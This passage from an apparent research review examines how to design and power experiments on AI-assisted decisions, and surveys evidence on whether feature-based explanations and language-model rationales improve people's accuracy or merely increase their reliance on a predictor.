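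An intermediate option is to test each person under several conditions, using different cases for each. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports one experiment with separate groups, so that trying one system would not affect people's view of another. In a second experiment, everyone tried both systems, which gave more statistical power. If people see explanations first and predictions alone later, habits from the first half can carry over, so experimenters should vary the order.

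### What participants know and what they earn

Suppose participants don't know whether a predictor is right 60% or 95% of the time. A fluent explanation may convince them that it is good, and if it is, their accuracy will rise. But a one-line notice of the predictor's accuracy might have done the same. Withholding the accuracy can therefore make explanations seem more useful than they are when the predictor is good. Stating the accuracy does not fully solve the problem, because people also watch how the predictor performs. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and that the effect of one could depend on the other. If an experimenter announces 90% accuracy and then shows a predictor that is wrong half the time, the results will partly reflect how people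 react to the discrepancy.

Feedback after each decision lets people learn when to doubt the predictor. It may also teach them to ignore a useless explanation, so the harm seen in the first few cases could fade. Without feedback, the experiment measures something closer to how people respond when they first see the predictor and its explanations. Hullman and colleagues point out that people learn very little from a single case, so experiments that rely on feedback tend to need many cases.

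People who earn the same whatever they answer may not read the explanations, which makes the groups' results more similar. Badly designed bonuses can have the same effect. In a pilot, Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus only for chess puzzles solved without a mistake, and people stopped working carefully after their first mistake. They then changed the rule so that each mistake cost 20% of a puzzle's bonus.

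The bonus should also reward what the researchers will measure. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a participant decides whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns 0.5 if the flight is on time and loses 1 if it is late. Not booking loses 0.5 if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is late. With these payoffs, a sensible person refuses any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay. A researcher who only counted how often people booked the flights that were on time would mark many of those refusals as errors.

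Hullman and colleagues examined 39 recent studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. This criticism applies less to studies that compare people shown a prediction and an explanation with people shown the prediction alone, since both groups lack the same facts. But the explanation may happen to supply one of those facts.

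### How many people does it take?

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a true effect of a given size. Suppose each group has 80 people who make 20 decisions each, and about 75% of the decisions are right. That is 1,600 decisions per group. If the decisions were all independent, the standard errors (the typical size of the chance error) would be:

one group's accuracy: √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,600) ≈ 1.1 points

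difference between two groups: √2 × 1.08 ≈ 1.5 points

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 points. But if the true effect were exactly 3 points, chance would push the measured difference below that threshold half the time. For 80% power, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, for a total of 2.8 standard errors, or about 4.3 points.

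This estimate is optimistic because people differ in skill, so one person's 20 decisions are not independent. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error of the difference between groups rises to 2.2 points and the detectable effect to about 6.1. Asking each person for more decisions helps only a little. Even with unlimited decisions, 80 people per group could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 4.4 points. Detecting a two-point effect with 20 decisions each would take about 740 people per group.

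*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) used simulations before the experiment to estimate the sample size it needed. Detecting five-point effects with 90% power, after correcting for testing several hypotheses, required about 500 people per group.

Ignoring differences in skill can also make a result look more certain than it is. Buçinca and colleagues reported that explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, with a p-value of 0.02, but only 19 people saw predictions alone. The reported statistics imply that the test treated all 2,016 answers as independent. If people's skill varied by ten points, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, and a six-point difference would no longer be significant. However, the researchers repeated the experiment and found the same main results. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition* avoided the problem by using a mixed-effects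 regression, which allows for each person's level of accuracy.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by one point and the standard error is 1.5 points. Only differences above 3 points in either direction would be significant, so any significant gain would be at least three times the true gain. About one in twenty significant results would have the wrong sign. If journals mostly publish significant results, a reader could find both large benefits and large harms in print when the true effect is close to zero.

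### "No significant difference"

Marusich and colleagues, whose experiment was the size assumed in the calculation above, found no significant effect of explanations on accuracy (p = 0.44). If explanations had no effect, differences at least as large as theirs would occur 44% of the time. The result does not show that explanations had no effect. Even if two of their groups had scored exactly the same, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from about −3 to +3 points, and it would have been wider if participants differed in skill.

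In the same experiment, neutrally worded reasons significantly increased reliance compared with predictions alone (p = 0.03). That doesn't contradict the result for accuracy, because with a predictor that is right about 70% of the time, each extra point of reliance adds only 0.4 points of accuracy if discernment stays the same. Reliance would have to rise by almost 11 points to raise accuracy by 4.3 points.

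Researchers need an equivalence test to show that two conditions are practically equal. They decide in advance on the largest difference they would consider unimportant, such as two points in either direction. They then test whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss larger than that, by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2.

With 80 people per group, the interval extends at least 2.5 points on each side of the measured difference, so the test could not confirm equivalence even if the groups scored exactly the same. If skill varies as much as before and the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of confirming equivalence requires roughly 800 people per group.

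*A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) applies a related Bayesian method to people working with artificial agents. Its researchers set a "region of practical equivalence" around zero and accepted an effect only if the range of most credible values lay entirely above that region. For one of their hypotheses, they estimated that an experiment with 25 people would meet this standard only 41% of the time. Choosing the region's width requires a judgement about the task. A difference of two percentage points in accuracy might not matter to a school deciding whom to tutor, but in cancer screening it could mean 20 more wrong diagnoses in every thousand.

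## Did explanations of a model's inputs improve decisions?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments in which some people saw only a model's predictions and others also saw explanations, with 7,706 participants in total. The explanations raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations on average. In the experiments described below, people's scores typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 11 percentage points, so this is a gain of about half a point to one point. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain this small.

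Early experiments had conflicting results. In one, highlighting the words that influenced a model's prediction raised people's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. In another, showing people how a model worked made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

### Splitting a prediction among its inputs

Feature-based explanations are easiest to make for linear models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues used a linear model that predicts apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. The model starts with a fixed amount and adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

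Take two one-bedroom apartments from their experiments. The first is ordinary, with one bathroom and 788 square feet. The second has three bathrooms and 726 square feet, a combination so odd that the researchers had to invent it. The model's price for the second apartment differs from its price for the first by:

bathrooms: (3 − 1) × $350,000 = +$700,000

floor area: (726 − 788) × $1,000 = −$62,000

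total: +$638,000

The first two amounts are the contributions of bathrooms and floor area. They account for the whole difference, because the fixed amount is the same for both apartments. Contributions depend on which apartments are compared, so bathrooms would contribute nothing if both apartments had three.

A linear model can also sort cases into two classes. For example, it can give each word in a review a positive or negative weight, add up the weights, and predict "deceptive" if the total is above zero and "genuine" if it is below. An explanation can then highlight the words with the largest weights.

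Opaque models such as neural networks have no short list of weights to show. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) builds an approximate list for one case at a time. To explain a prediction about a review, it creates many variants by deleting different words, runs the opaque model on each variant and fits a linear model to the results. The variants closest to the original count most. The linear model's weights describe the opaque model's behaviour near that review and may be wrong for another.

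SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) adds inputs one at a time and averages how much each one changes the prediction over all the orders in which they could be added. Suppose a model gives an average student a 50% chance of passing. Given only the fact that a student has never failed a class, it predicts 60%. Given only the fact that the student wants to go to university, it stays at 50%, and given both facts it predicts 90%. The clean record raises the prediction by 10 points if added first and 40 if added second, so its contribution is 25. The wish to go to university adds nothing if added first and 30 points if added second, so its contribution is 15. The two contributions add up to the 40-point rise. Ten inputs can be added in more than three million orders, so software usually estimates the averages or uses shortcuts to calculate them.

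Both methods show what moved the prediction, but not whether the prediction is right. The contributions for the three-bathroom apartment add up exactly, even though the extra $638,000 is absurd.

### Ten points from highlighted words

Bansal and colleagues discuss an experiment on fake hotel reviews from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). Lai and Tan used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half genuine and half invented by paid crowd workers. A linear model classified 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly. Each group had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every right answer.

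People without help did little better than chance, while those who saw only the model's prediction were right 61.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 69.7% when people saw the prediction with two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive, and to 72.5% when they saw it with a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights. The heatmap therefore raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points over the prediction alone, but people would still have done much better by copying the model.

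Almost all of this gain seems to have come from greater reliance. At p = 0.87, accuracy is 0.13 + 0.74r + 0.23d. People with the heatmap followed 78.7% of the predictions, which means their discernment was about 6 percentage points. If the people who saw the bare prediction had a discernment of between 0 and 10 points, they must have followed 63 to 66% of the predictions. The heatmap would then have raised reliance by around 14 points, which would add about ten points of accuracy.

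Lai and Tan also tried a sham heatmap that shaded random words. People who saw it followed 73.4% of the predictions, so more than half of the increase in reliance came from shading that contained no information. The researchers take the remaining five points as a sign that people learned something valuable from the real heatmap. The real heatmap was more persuasive, but people who saw it did not follow right predictions significantly more often than wrong ones, so it is hard to argue that they had learned when to trust the model.

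A one-sentence notice of the model's accuracy worked as well as the heatmap. People who saw the prediction and a notice that the model was about 87% accurate, but no explanation, scored 74.6%. Bansal and colleagues list this figure for assisted people, so it can't be evidence that explanations help. Even a false notice that the model was 50% accurate made people significantly more accurate than the prediction alone did. That effect mostly disappeared when the notice added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

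### When people are as good as the model

Persuading people to follow the model improved accuracy so much in this task because most of their overrides were wrong. By the same arithmetic, people who saw only the prediction overrode it about 35 times in every hundred reviews, and about 30 of those were wrong. With the heatmap, they made roughly twelve fewer wrong overrides and only one or two fewer right ones.

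Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on beer reviews, where people were about as accurate as the model and so had little to gain by copying it. About 100 people in each group judged 50 reviews, with an extra bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the model. Those who saw the prediction and a confidence score were five percentage points more accurate than the model, so their overrides must have fixed more errors than they introduced. An explanation that discouraged a typical override would have made these people less accurate.

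The words highlighted by LIME made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Participants in a pilot with a simpler model had wanted better explanations, so one of the researchers also picked out short, convincing phrases by hand. People who saw these phrases did not do significantly better either.

The table sets these two experiments beside the one by Buçinca and colleagues on the fat content of food.

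| Task | Person alone | Predictor alone | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| Fat content of food | 46% | 75% | 68% | 74% |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | 88% |

Explanations helped in the two tasks where the model was far better than people, but not in the one where the model and people were about equal. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways. In the beer experiment, people who saw no explanation still saw a confidence score, which gave them some warning of likely errors. Lai and Tan compared their heatmap with a label alone, which is easier to improve on.

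In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested people on two tasks using tabular data. Participants judged either whether someone had a high income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. The model was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. Its explanations were "anchors", if-then rules naming a few inputs that are enough to fix the prediction whatever the other inputs are. Each of the 300 participants judged 50 cases and got feedback after every answer, with 50 participants assigned to each combination of task and kind of help.

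People predicted incomes more accurately with the model's prediction than without it, and adding the rule made no significant difference (p = 0.28). No form of help significantly improved their predictions of reoffending. Unaided people were already right 63.7% of the time on that task, so copying the model would have raised their accuracy by only five or six percentage points.

Of the 100 people who saw only the model's predictions, ten were more accurate than the predictions they saw, compared with four of the 100 who also saw rules. These numbers are small, but they are no sign that the rules helped people improve on the model.

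Alufaisan and colleagues are too confident in saying that low statistical power does not explain why they found no meaningful effect. Scores in the unaided reoffending group had a standard deviation of about nine points. If the other groups varied as much, a comparison of 50 people with 50 others could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. An effect the size of Haag's average would almost certainly have gone undetected.

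### Showing people the model's arithmetic

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it goes wrong. In the first, everyone who had a model's help saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. For some, the model used all eight facts, and for others it used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Half of the people with each model could see its weights, and the other half could not.

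People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. All the assisted groups would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model. Bansal and colleagues report average errors of $331,000 for unaided people, $232,000 for assisted people and $200,000 for the model.

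The apartment with three bathrooms tested whether people would notice a model's mistake. People who had the model's help priced it higher than unaided people did, and those who could see the model's weights stayed closest to its inflated price. The apartment was invented and had no true price, so these answers could not be scored for accuracy. But the researchers also included a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and people who saw the weights made larger errors on it than people who didn't. Both results appeared again in a second experiment, which divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to those in the rest of the United States.

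Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked how odd the apartment was because the weights gave them too much to read. Another possibility was anchoring. People had guessed the model's price before giving their own, and those who could see the weights guessed it more accurately, so they had a higher number in mind.

In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the harm from seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, people neither priced the apartments first nor guessed the model's price, and the harm returned, so guessing the model's price could not fully explain it. Seeing the weights made no significant difference among people in the fourth experiment who also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

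This supports the overload explanation, although the researchers knew which apartments were unusual and could place the warnings accordingly. They suggest a real system could use a second model to detect unusual cases. Their experiments also covered only one kind of model and one neighbourhood, and the participants were not property experts.

The weights helped the researchers, who had time to look for flaws, find one. At $350,000 per bathroom, the model would give silly prices for small apartments with several bathrooms, which is why the researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment. Participants pricing a series of apartments mostly missed the flaw. Feature-based explanations may be more useful for inspecting a model before anyone uses it than for judging individual predictions.

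### What the pooled results add

Haag's average effect of 0.09 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16, which barely excludes zero. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, looking at problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after the fact. The average effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero.

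Explanations that showed the importance of inputs had an average effect of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change to the inputs would have changed the prediction. These differences could be due to chance, so they are not a good reason to prefer one format.

Chance accounted for about half of the variation between the results (I² = 50%). Removing five unusual results cut I² to 15% and barely changed the average. This is some evidence against the idea that explanations help a lot in some settings and do a lot of harm in others. But Haag could not test whether the effect depended on the accuracy of the predictions, partly because many studies did not report the necessary data. The accuracy formula suggests that this is one of the first things to check.

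An earlier pooled analysis reached a similar average with far fewer people. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled eleven comparisons with 999 observations and found an effect of 0.07 (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30, I² 57%). They had too little data to rule out much. They estimated that the true effect in a new experiment might lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, which is a loss of about six points to a gain of about seven if scores have a standard deviation of ten points.

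The two analyses define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score as an explanation, whereas Haag's comparison groups include people who saw a prediction with a confidence score. This may have made Haag's average a little smaller, because people can already use a confidence score to spot doubtful predictions.

Both analyses found a much larger benefit when they compared people who had predictions and explanations with people who had no help. The benefit was 0.52 standard deviations in Haag's analysis and 0.59 in the earlier one. Most of it must come from the predictions.

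Whether people and models together beat the better of the two is a separate question. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Martech Zone misreports this as combinations doing worse than "either working alone". In the hotel experiment, for example, assisted people did worse than the model but far better than unaided people, which counts as a loss in this comparison.

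Combinations of people and AI were more promising in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which people who are less accurate than the AI make the final decision and lower its accuracy. Neither result shows whether explanations helped, since people can improve or worsen a model's answers with or without an explanation. The results do suggest that people were least likely to improve on the model in the tasks where explanations looked most useful, which were those where the model was far more accurate than people.

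### Did the material make the difference?

Alufaisan and colleagues suggest another reason why explanations helped with hotel reviews and food but not with incomes or reoffending. Explanations may need material that people understand intuitively. Anyone can check a photograph of a meal for the listed ingredients, but a rule about reoffending is much harder to check because most people don't know how often defendants of a given age and record are arrested again.

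This is plausible, but the beer reviews count against it. Unaided people judged most of them correctly and could easily tell whether a highlighted phrase was praise or complaint, yet the highlights did not help. The hotel reviews also fit the idea poorly, because people could read them easily but had no intuition about which words indicated a fake. One participant in that experiment said they had counted the uses of "my" and "I" because a deceptive review in the training examples had contained many of them.

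Familiar material may help mainly when the model makes mistakes that people would not make themselves. Bansal and colleagues also ran their experiment on book reviews, where highlights improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews that the model got wrong, which most unaided people had judged correctly. The researchers think that participants saw obvious mistakes early and became more careful about the model's advice. Feedback after every answer would have made this easier. But accuracy over all the book reviews was not significantly higher with highlights than with a confidence score.

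## Do rationales written by language models improve decisions?

When an explanation consists of highlighted words or a list of weights, readers must work out for themselves why an input should matter. A language model can write the reasons out in full, but it produces them differently from feature-based methods. LIME and SHAP calculate their weights by changing a model's inputs and recording how the prediction changes. A language model writes a rationale as it writes any other text, one word or piece of a word at a time, following patterns in its training data. Nothing in this process checks the stated reasons against whatever produced the answer. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues therefore treat such rationales as plausible stories that fit the model's output, without claiming that they reveal how the model works.

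Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o for several versions of its rationale for the 17-year-old student, and it predicted "Pass" each time. In one version, it wrote that the student would succeed "despite having parents with only high school education". In another, it cited the same schooling as proof of "a family background that values education". The parents' education can hardly have counted both for and against the student, so at least one version probably misdescribes how GPT-4o reached its answer. The prompts also told GPT-4o to give its answer first, so it wrote "Pass" before any reasons.

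Some rationales have a firmer basis because a language model writes them from the SHAP contributions calculated for another model, and a reader can check the prose against those numbers. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues in which people found such prose more convincing than the contributions alone in 93% of cases. The prose also improved their understanding of the model's reasoning but had no effect on whether their decisions agreed with the model's.

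### Plain reasons, persuasive reasons and propaganda

Marusich and colleagues divided 320 people evenly among eight groups, four judging students and four judging incomes. In each task, one group saw only GPT-4o's prediction and the other three also saw a rationale. The researchers asked the model only for an explanation to get the neutral rationales. They asked for "a persuasive style" to get the mildly persuasive ones and "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" to get the extreme ones.

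One of the income records describes a 28-year-old married manager with a degree and large capital gains. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000 a year, although she worked only 28 hours a week. All three rationales mention her short hours, which should make a reader hesitate, but explain them away. The neutral one says the hours are less than full-time, then adds that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. The mildly persuasive one suggests that her hourly wage may be high. The propaganda describes her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" and calls her short hours a strategic choice.

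The researchers kept only records for which all three prompts had produced the same prediction, so the groups saw different text but the same predictions. The text appeared word by word to discourage participants from skipping it. After each decision, participants rated their confidence and learned whether they had been right.

Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive text would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. They detected no difference in accuracy (p = 0.44), but people who saw neutral rationales followed GPT-4o significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. The increase with mildly persuasive rationales fell just short of significance, and reliance tapered off with the propaganda, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

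Accuracy didn't rise with reliance, even though following a more accurate predictor usually helps. This is because, with rationales, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. People who saw no rationale followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones.

These changes could cancel out. With a predictor that is right 70% of the time, five more percentage points of reliance add two points of accuracy, and a fall of about five points in discernment removes them. This would explain why accuracy stayed flat. However, the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and the experiment was too small to detect a two-point change reliably.

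They also counted how many of the 80 people in each condition were more accurate than the predictions they saw:

| What people saw | People who beat the predictor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 24 | 30.0% |
| Neutral rationale | 25 | 31.2% |
| Mildly persuasive rationale | 18 | 22.5% |
| Propaganda | 19 | 23.8% |

The lower shares with persuasive text could be due to chance. Even if we combine the two persuasive conditions and compare them with the other two, the gap of 7.5 points is only about one and a half standard errors. But neutral reasons clearly did not produce many people who could improve on GPT-4o.

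The propaganda also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the full text appeared on the screen. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and found broadly similar patterns in the text. They don't expect newer rationales to change the results much, but they didn't show any to participants.

### A small gain in pricing used cars

Rationales did raise accuracy in a later experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices in online advertisements were reasonable or too high. Each person saw the photographs and technical details of 16 cars, and a verdict on each from OpenAI's model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict was right for 75% of them.

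There were four groups of 60. One saw only GPT-5.1's overall verdict, and another saw that verdict with a rationale. The other two also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, one group without rationales and the other with a rationale for each.

Across both ways of presenting the verdicts, accuracy averaged about 62.5% without rationales and 65.4% with them. The odds of a right decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 16% higher with a rationale (odds ratio 1.16). This result narrowly passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test for an improvement (p = 0.025). The two-sided 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.00 to 1.33, so the true effect could be close to zero.

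Most of the gain in accuracy came from people relying on the predictor more. With rationales, they followed 74.6% of its right verdicts instead of 69.9%, and 62.3% of its wrong ones instead of 60.0%. Overall reliance rose by about four percentage points, which adds two points of accuracy when the predictor is right 75% of the time. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, rose from 9.9 to 12.3 points, which adds another 0.9. The change in discernment could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.4), and all the evidence on wrong verdicts came from 16 cars.

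These buyers resemble the wary teacher in the earlier example, who became more accurate by deferring more often. Across all four groups, people overrode about 30% of the verdicts, and roughly two thirds of those overrides were mistakes. Anything that discouraged overriding would probably have raised their accuracy. Even the best group, which saw three verdicts and three rationales, was right only 66.9% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.1.

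Showing people the separate verdicts had a similar effect. When the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct overall verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered rejection of wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had arranged for GPT-5.1 to be right equally often whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

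### Screening ideas for a competition

The predictions about students, incomes and cars were all made in online experiments. Lane and colleagues studied people screening real entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community) read 48 submissions on health equity and decided which met the minimum standard for the next round.

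GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission and, if it recommended failing, named the criteria the submission did not meet. Each evaluator was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a rationale.

In the early version of the paper, people who saw an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale, were nine percentage points more likely to fail a submission than people without AI help. When the reason for failing was a subjective criterion, which calls for personal judgement, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The recommendation worked just as well without a rationale for objective criteria, which concern facts that people can check. Experts and volunteers responded in the same way.

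*The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of this version, described recommendations with rationales as particularly effective because the reasons gave them credibility and context. But the rationales made people more likely to agree with GPT-4, not necessarily to choose better submissions.

A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3,002 screening decisions and measured their quality. People with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with GPT-4's recommendation, especially when it was to reject an idea. They also made better decisions than people working alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Adding rationales made people more likely to follow the recommendations but did not further improve their decisions.

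The results in the newest version are less favourable to rationales. Bare recommendations improved decision quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). People who read rationales were particularly likely to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejection, so they rejected more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

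It isn't clear how much changed between the two versions. The newer finding could mean that people with rationales no longer did better than people without AI, which would contradict the earlier result. Or it could mean that people with rationales did no better than people who saw only the recommendations, which the 2025 version had already reported.

*When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a Computerworld article reposted by APH Networks, goes further and states that people did better when they received no reasons. This may be true, but it does not follow from a significant improvement in one group and no significant improvement in the other. If recommendations alone raised quality by four points and recommendations with rationales raised it by three, only the four-point gain might be significant, even though the groups would hardly differ. Testing the claim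 requires a direct comparison between the two groups.

The two versions also describe overrides differently. In the early version, people who clicked more while considering a recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale. According to the newest version, rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. Both claims could be true if a few people examine a rationale critically and most don't. But nobody assigned people to click more, and those who did may have already doubted GPT-4.

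### When experts decide what counts as right

A school eventually learns whether a student passed, but there is no record of whether a health project deserved to reach the next round. The MIT Solve researchers therefore compared the evaluators' decisions with an expert panel's. Lane and colleagues themselves note that the quality of a creative idea can be hard to measure even after someone has carried it out. The car prices have a milder version of this problem, because three car experts decided which ones were reasonable.

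Experts make mistakes too, and random ones hide differences between groups. Suppose that a panel is wrong about a share q of the submissions, and that its errors are unrelated to the evaluators' own. If an evaluator is truly right with probability a, then:

agreement with the panel = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = q + (1 − 2q)a

The measured difference in accuracy is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2q. If the panel is wrong about 20% of the submissions (q = 0.2), a true gap of five points between two groups will look like a gap of three. This makes a small benefit or harm from rationales harder to detect, but it doesn't change the direction of the effect.

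Shared tastes are a bigger problem. If the panel and GPT-4 both favour well-written proposals, following GPT-4 will look wise even when the writing has little to do with the project. If the panel likes unusual ideas more than the competition's organisers do, rejecting one will look like an error even when it was a reasonable choice. Lane and colleagues report concerning evidence that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential, although "high potential" is also somebody's judgement.

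Expert opinion is still a sensible standard here, since the organisers would otherwise have used experts to make the decisions. However, it measures only whether rationales help less experienced screeners choose what experts would choose. The two kinds of error also have different consequences, because a weak idea that passes the first round will be reviewed again, while a good idea that fails may never be. More wrong rejections could therefore do real damage even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

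### More confidence, but no better answers

In the three-stage puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. This result is not purely about written rationales, because the experiment combined two kinds of explanation. In one half, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a prediction and a written rationale. In the other, DCNet gave a prediction and a heatmap showing which parts of the picture had affected its output.

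The AI's advertised accuracy of about 76% is also a poor benchmark for the participants' accuracy. It is roughly the average of DCNet's 87.9% on a large set of test puzzles and Claude's 10 right answers out of 16. The researchers also analyzed 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and the percentages they report imply that the AI was right in only 108 of them, or 52%. Always switching to the AI's answer in those trials would have produced only slightly better accuracy than the participants achieved.

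In those trials, people answered correctly 64.8% of the time after seeing a correct prediction and 62.0% of the time after also seeing its explanation. When the prediction was wrong, they answered correctly 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. There was no sign that explanations helped people spot wrong predictions, although 27 people are too few to rule it out.

According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper was first titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. The researchers gave it a more cautious title and conclusion in August 2026. In the puzzle experiment with separate groups, people shown rationales corrected fewer than half as many wrong predictions as people shown probabilities, but the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant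 (p = 0.055).

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether confidence depends on what a rationale contains. Their results need a large caveat because no people took part. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the rationales and also read them, making 2,730 judgements about a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. The rationales put that model's SHAP contributions into prose.

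In one task, the readers estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. They already had the inputs, the SHAP contributions and the model's general performance. They were right 45.0% of the time without a rationale, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a sham one written about a different week. In a separate run without a rationale, they were right 41.7% of the time, so the differences between these figures may be mostly noise.

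Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a rationale, 3.95 with a real one and 3.90 with a sham. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raised confidence. This is plausible, but the increase with the sham was borderline (p = 0.051), and the lack of a significant difference between real and sham rationales (p = 0.12) does not prove that they raise confidence equally.

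Rationales were most clearly harmful when forecasts were based on corrupted data. The researchers altered the records of earlier weeks' electricity use, making winter consumption implausibly low and summer consumption implausibly high, and then ran the forecasting model again. Readers had to say whether each forecast was reliable. Rationales reduced the share of forecasts based on corrupted data that readers caught from 30% to 15%, although they made readers slightly better at recognizing normal forecasts as reliable.

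The rationales described the model's calculations correctly, but they left out that the data made no sense for the season and presented the resulting forecast as reasonable. A person who knows what heating costs in January might notice the problem, or might be reassured by a tidy account of the numbers. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more susceptible to such rationales than language models are, but their experiment can't test this.

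### A large gain on law-school questions

Rationales did much better in another experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*. Eighty university students each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which asks people to analyse short written arguments. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, and the researchers chose questions so that it got six right and four wrong.

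Students who saw only ChatGPT-5's predictions were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw its rationales were right 72.5% of the time, well above ChatGPT-5's 60%. They accepted 89.2% of the right predictions, compared with 62.5% for students without rationales, which accounts for 16 of the 24 percentage points gained. Unlike the car buyers, they also replaced wrong predictions with right answers much more often, 47.5% of the time instead of 27.5%, which accounts for the other eight points.

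ChatGPT-5 was prompted to write a sentence or two about each of the four possible answers and how it related to the argument. A student answering the question could compare these comments with the text on the screen, and might spot the right answer even when ChatGPT-5 had chosen another. In the student-performance task, by contrast, GPT-4o's rationale supported a single answer, and participants could not confirm from the record that a student who studies regularly had passed.

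The format and the task are only two of the possible reasons. The puzzle and LSAT experiments used different models and different kinds of questions, so the researchers can't say which difference mattered. Each group had only 20 students, and the results on correcting errors come from just four questions. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and error correction, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. But a gain of 24 points is too large to dismiss as chance, even in a small study.

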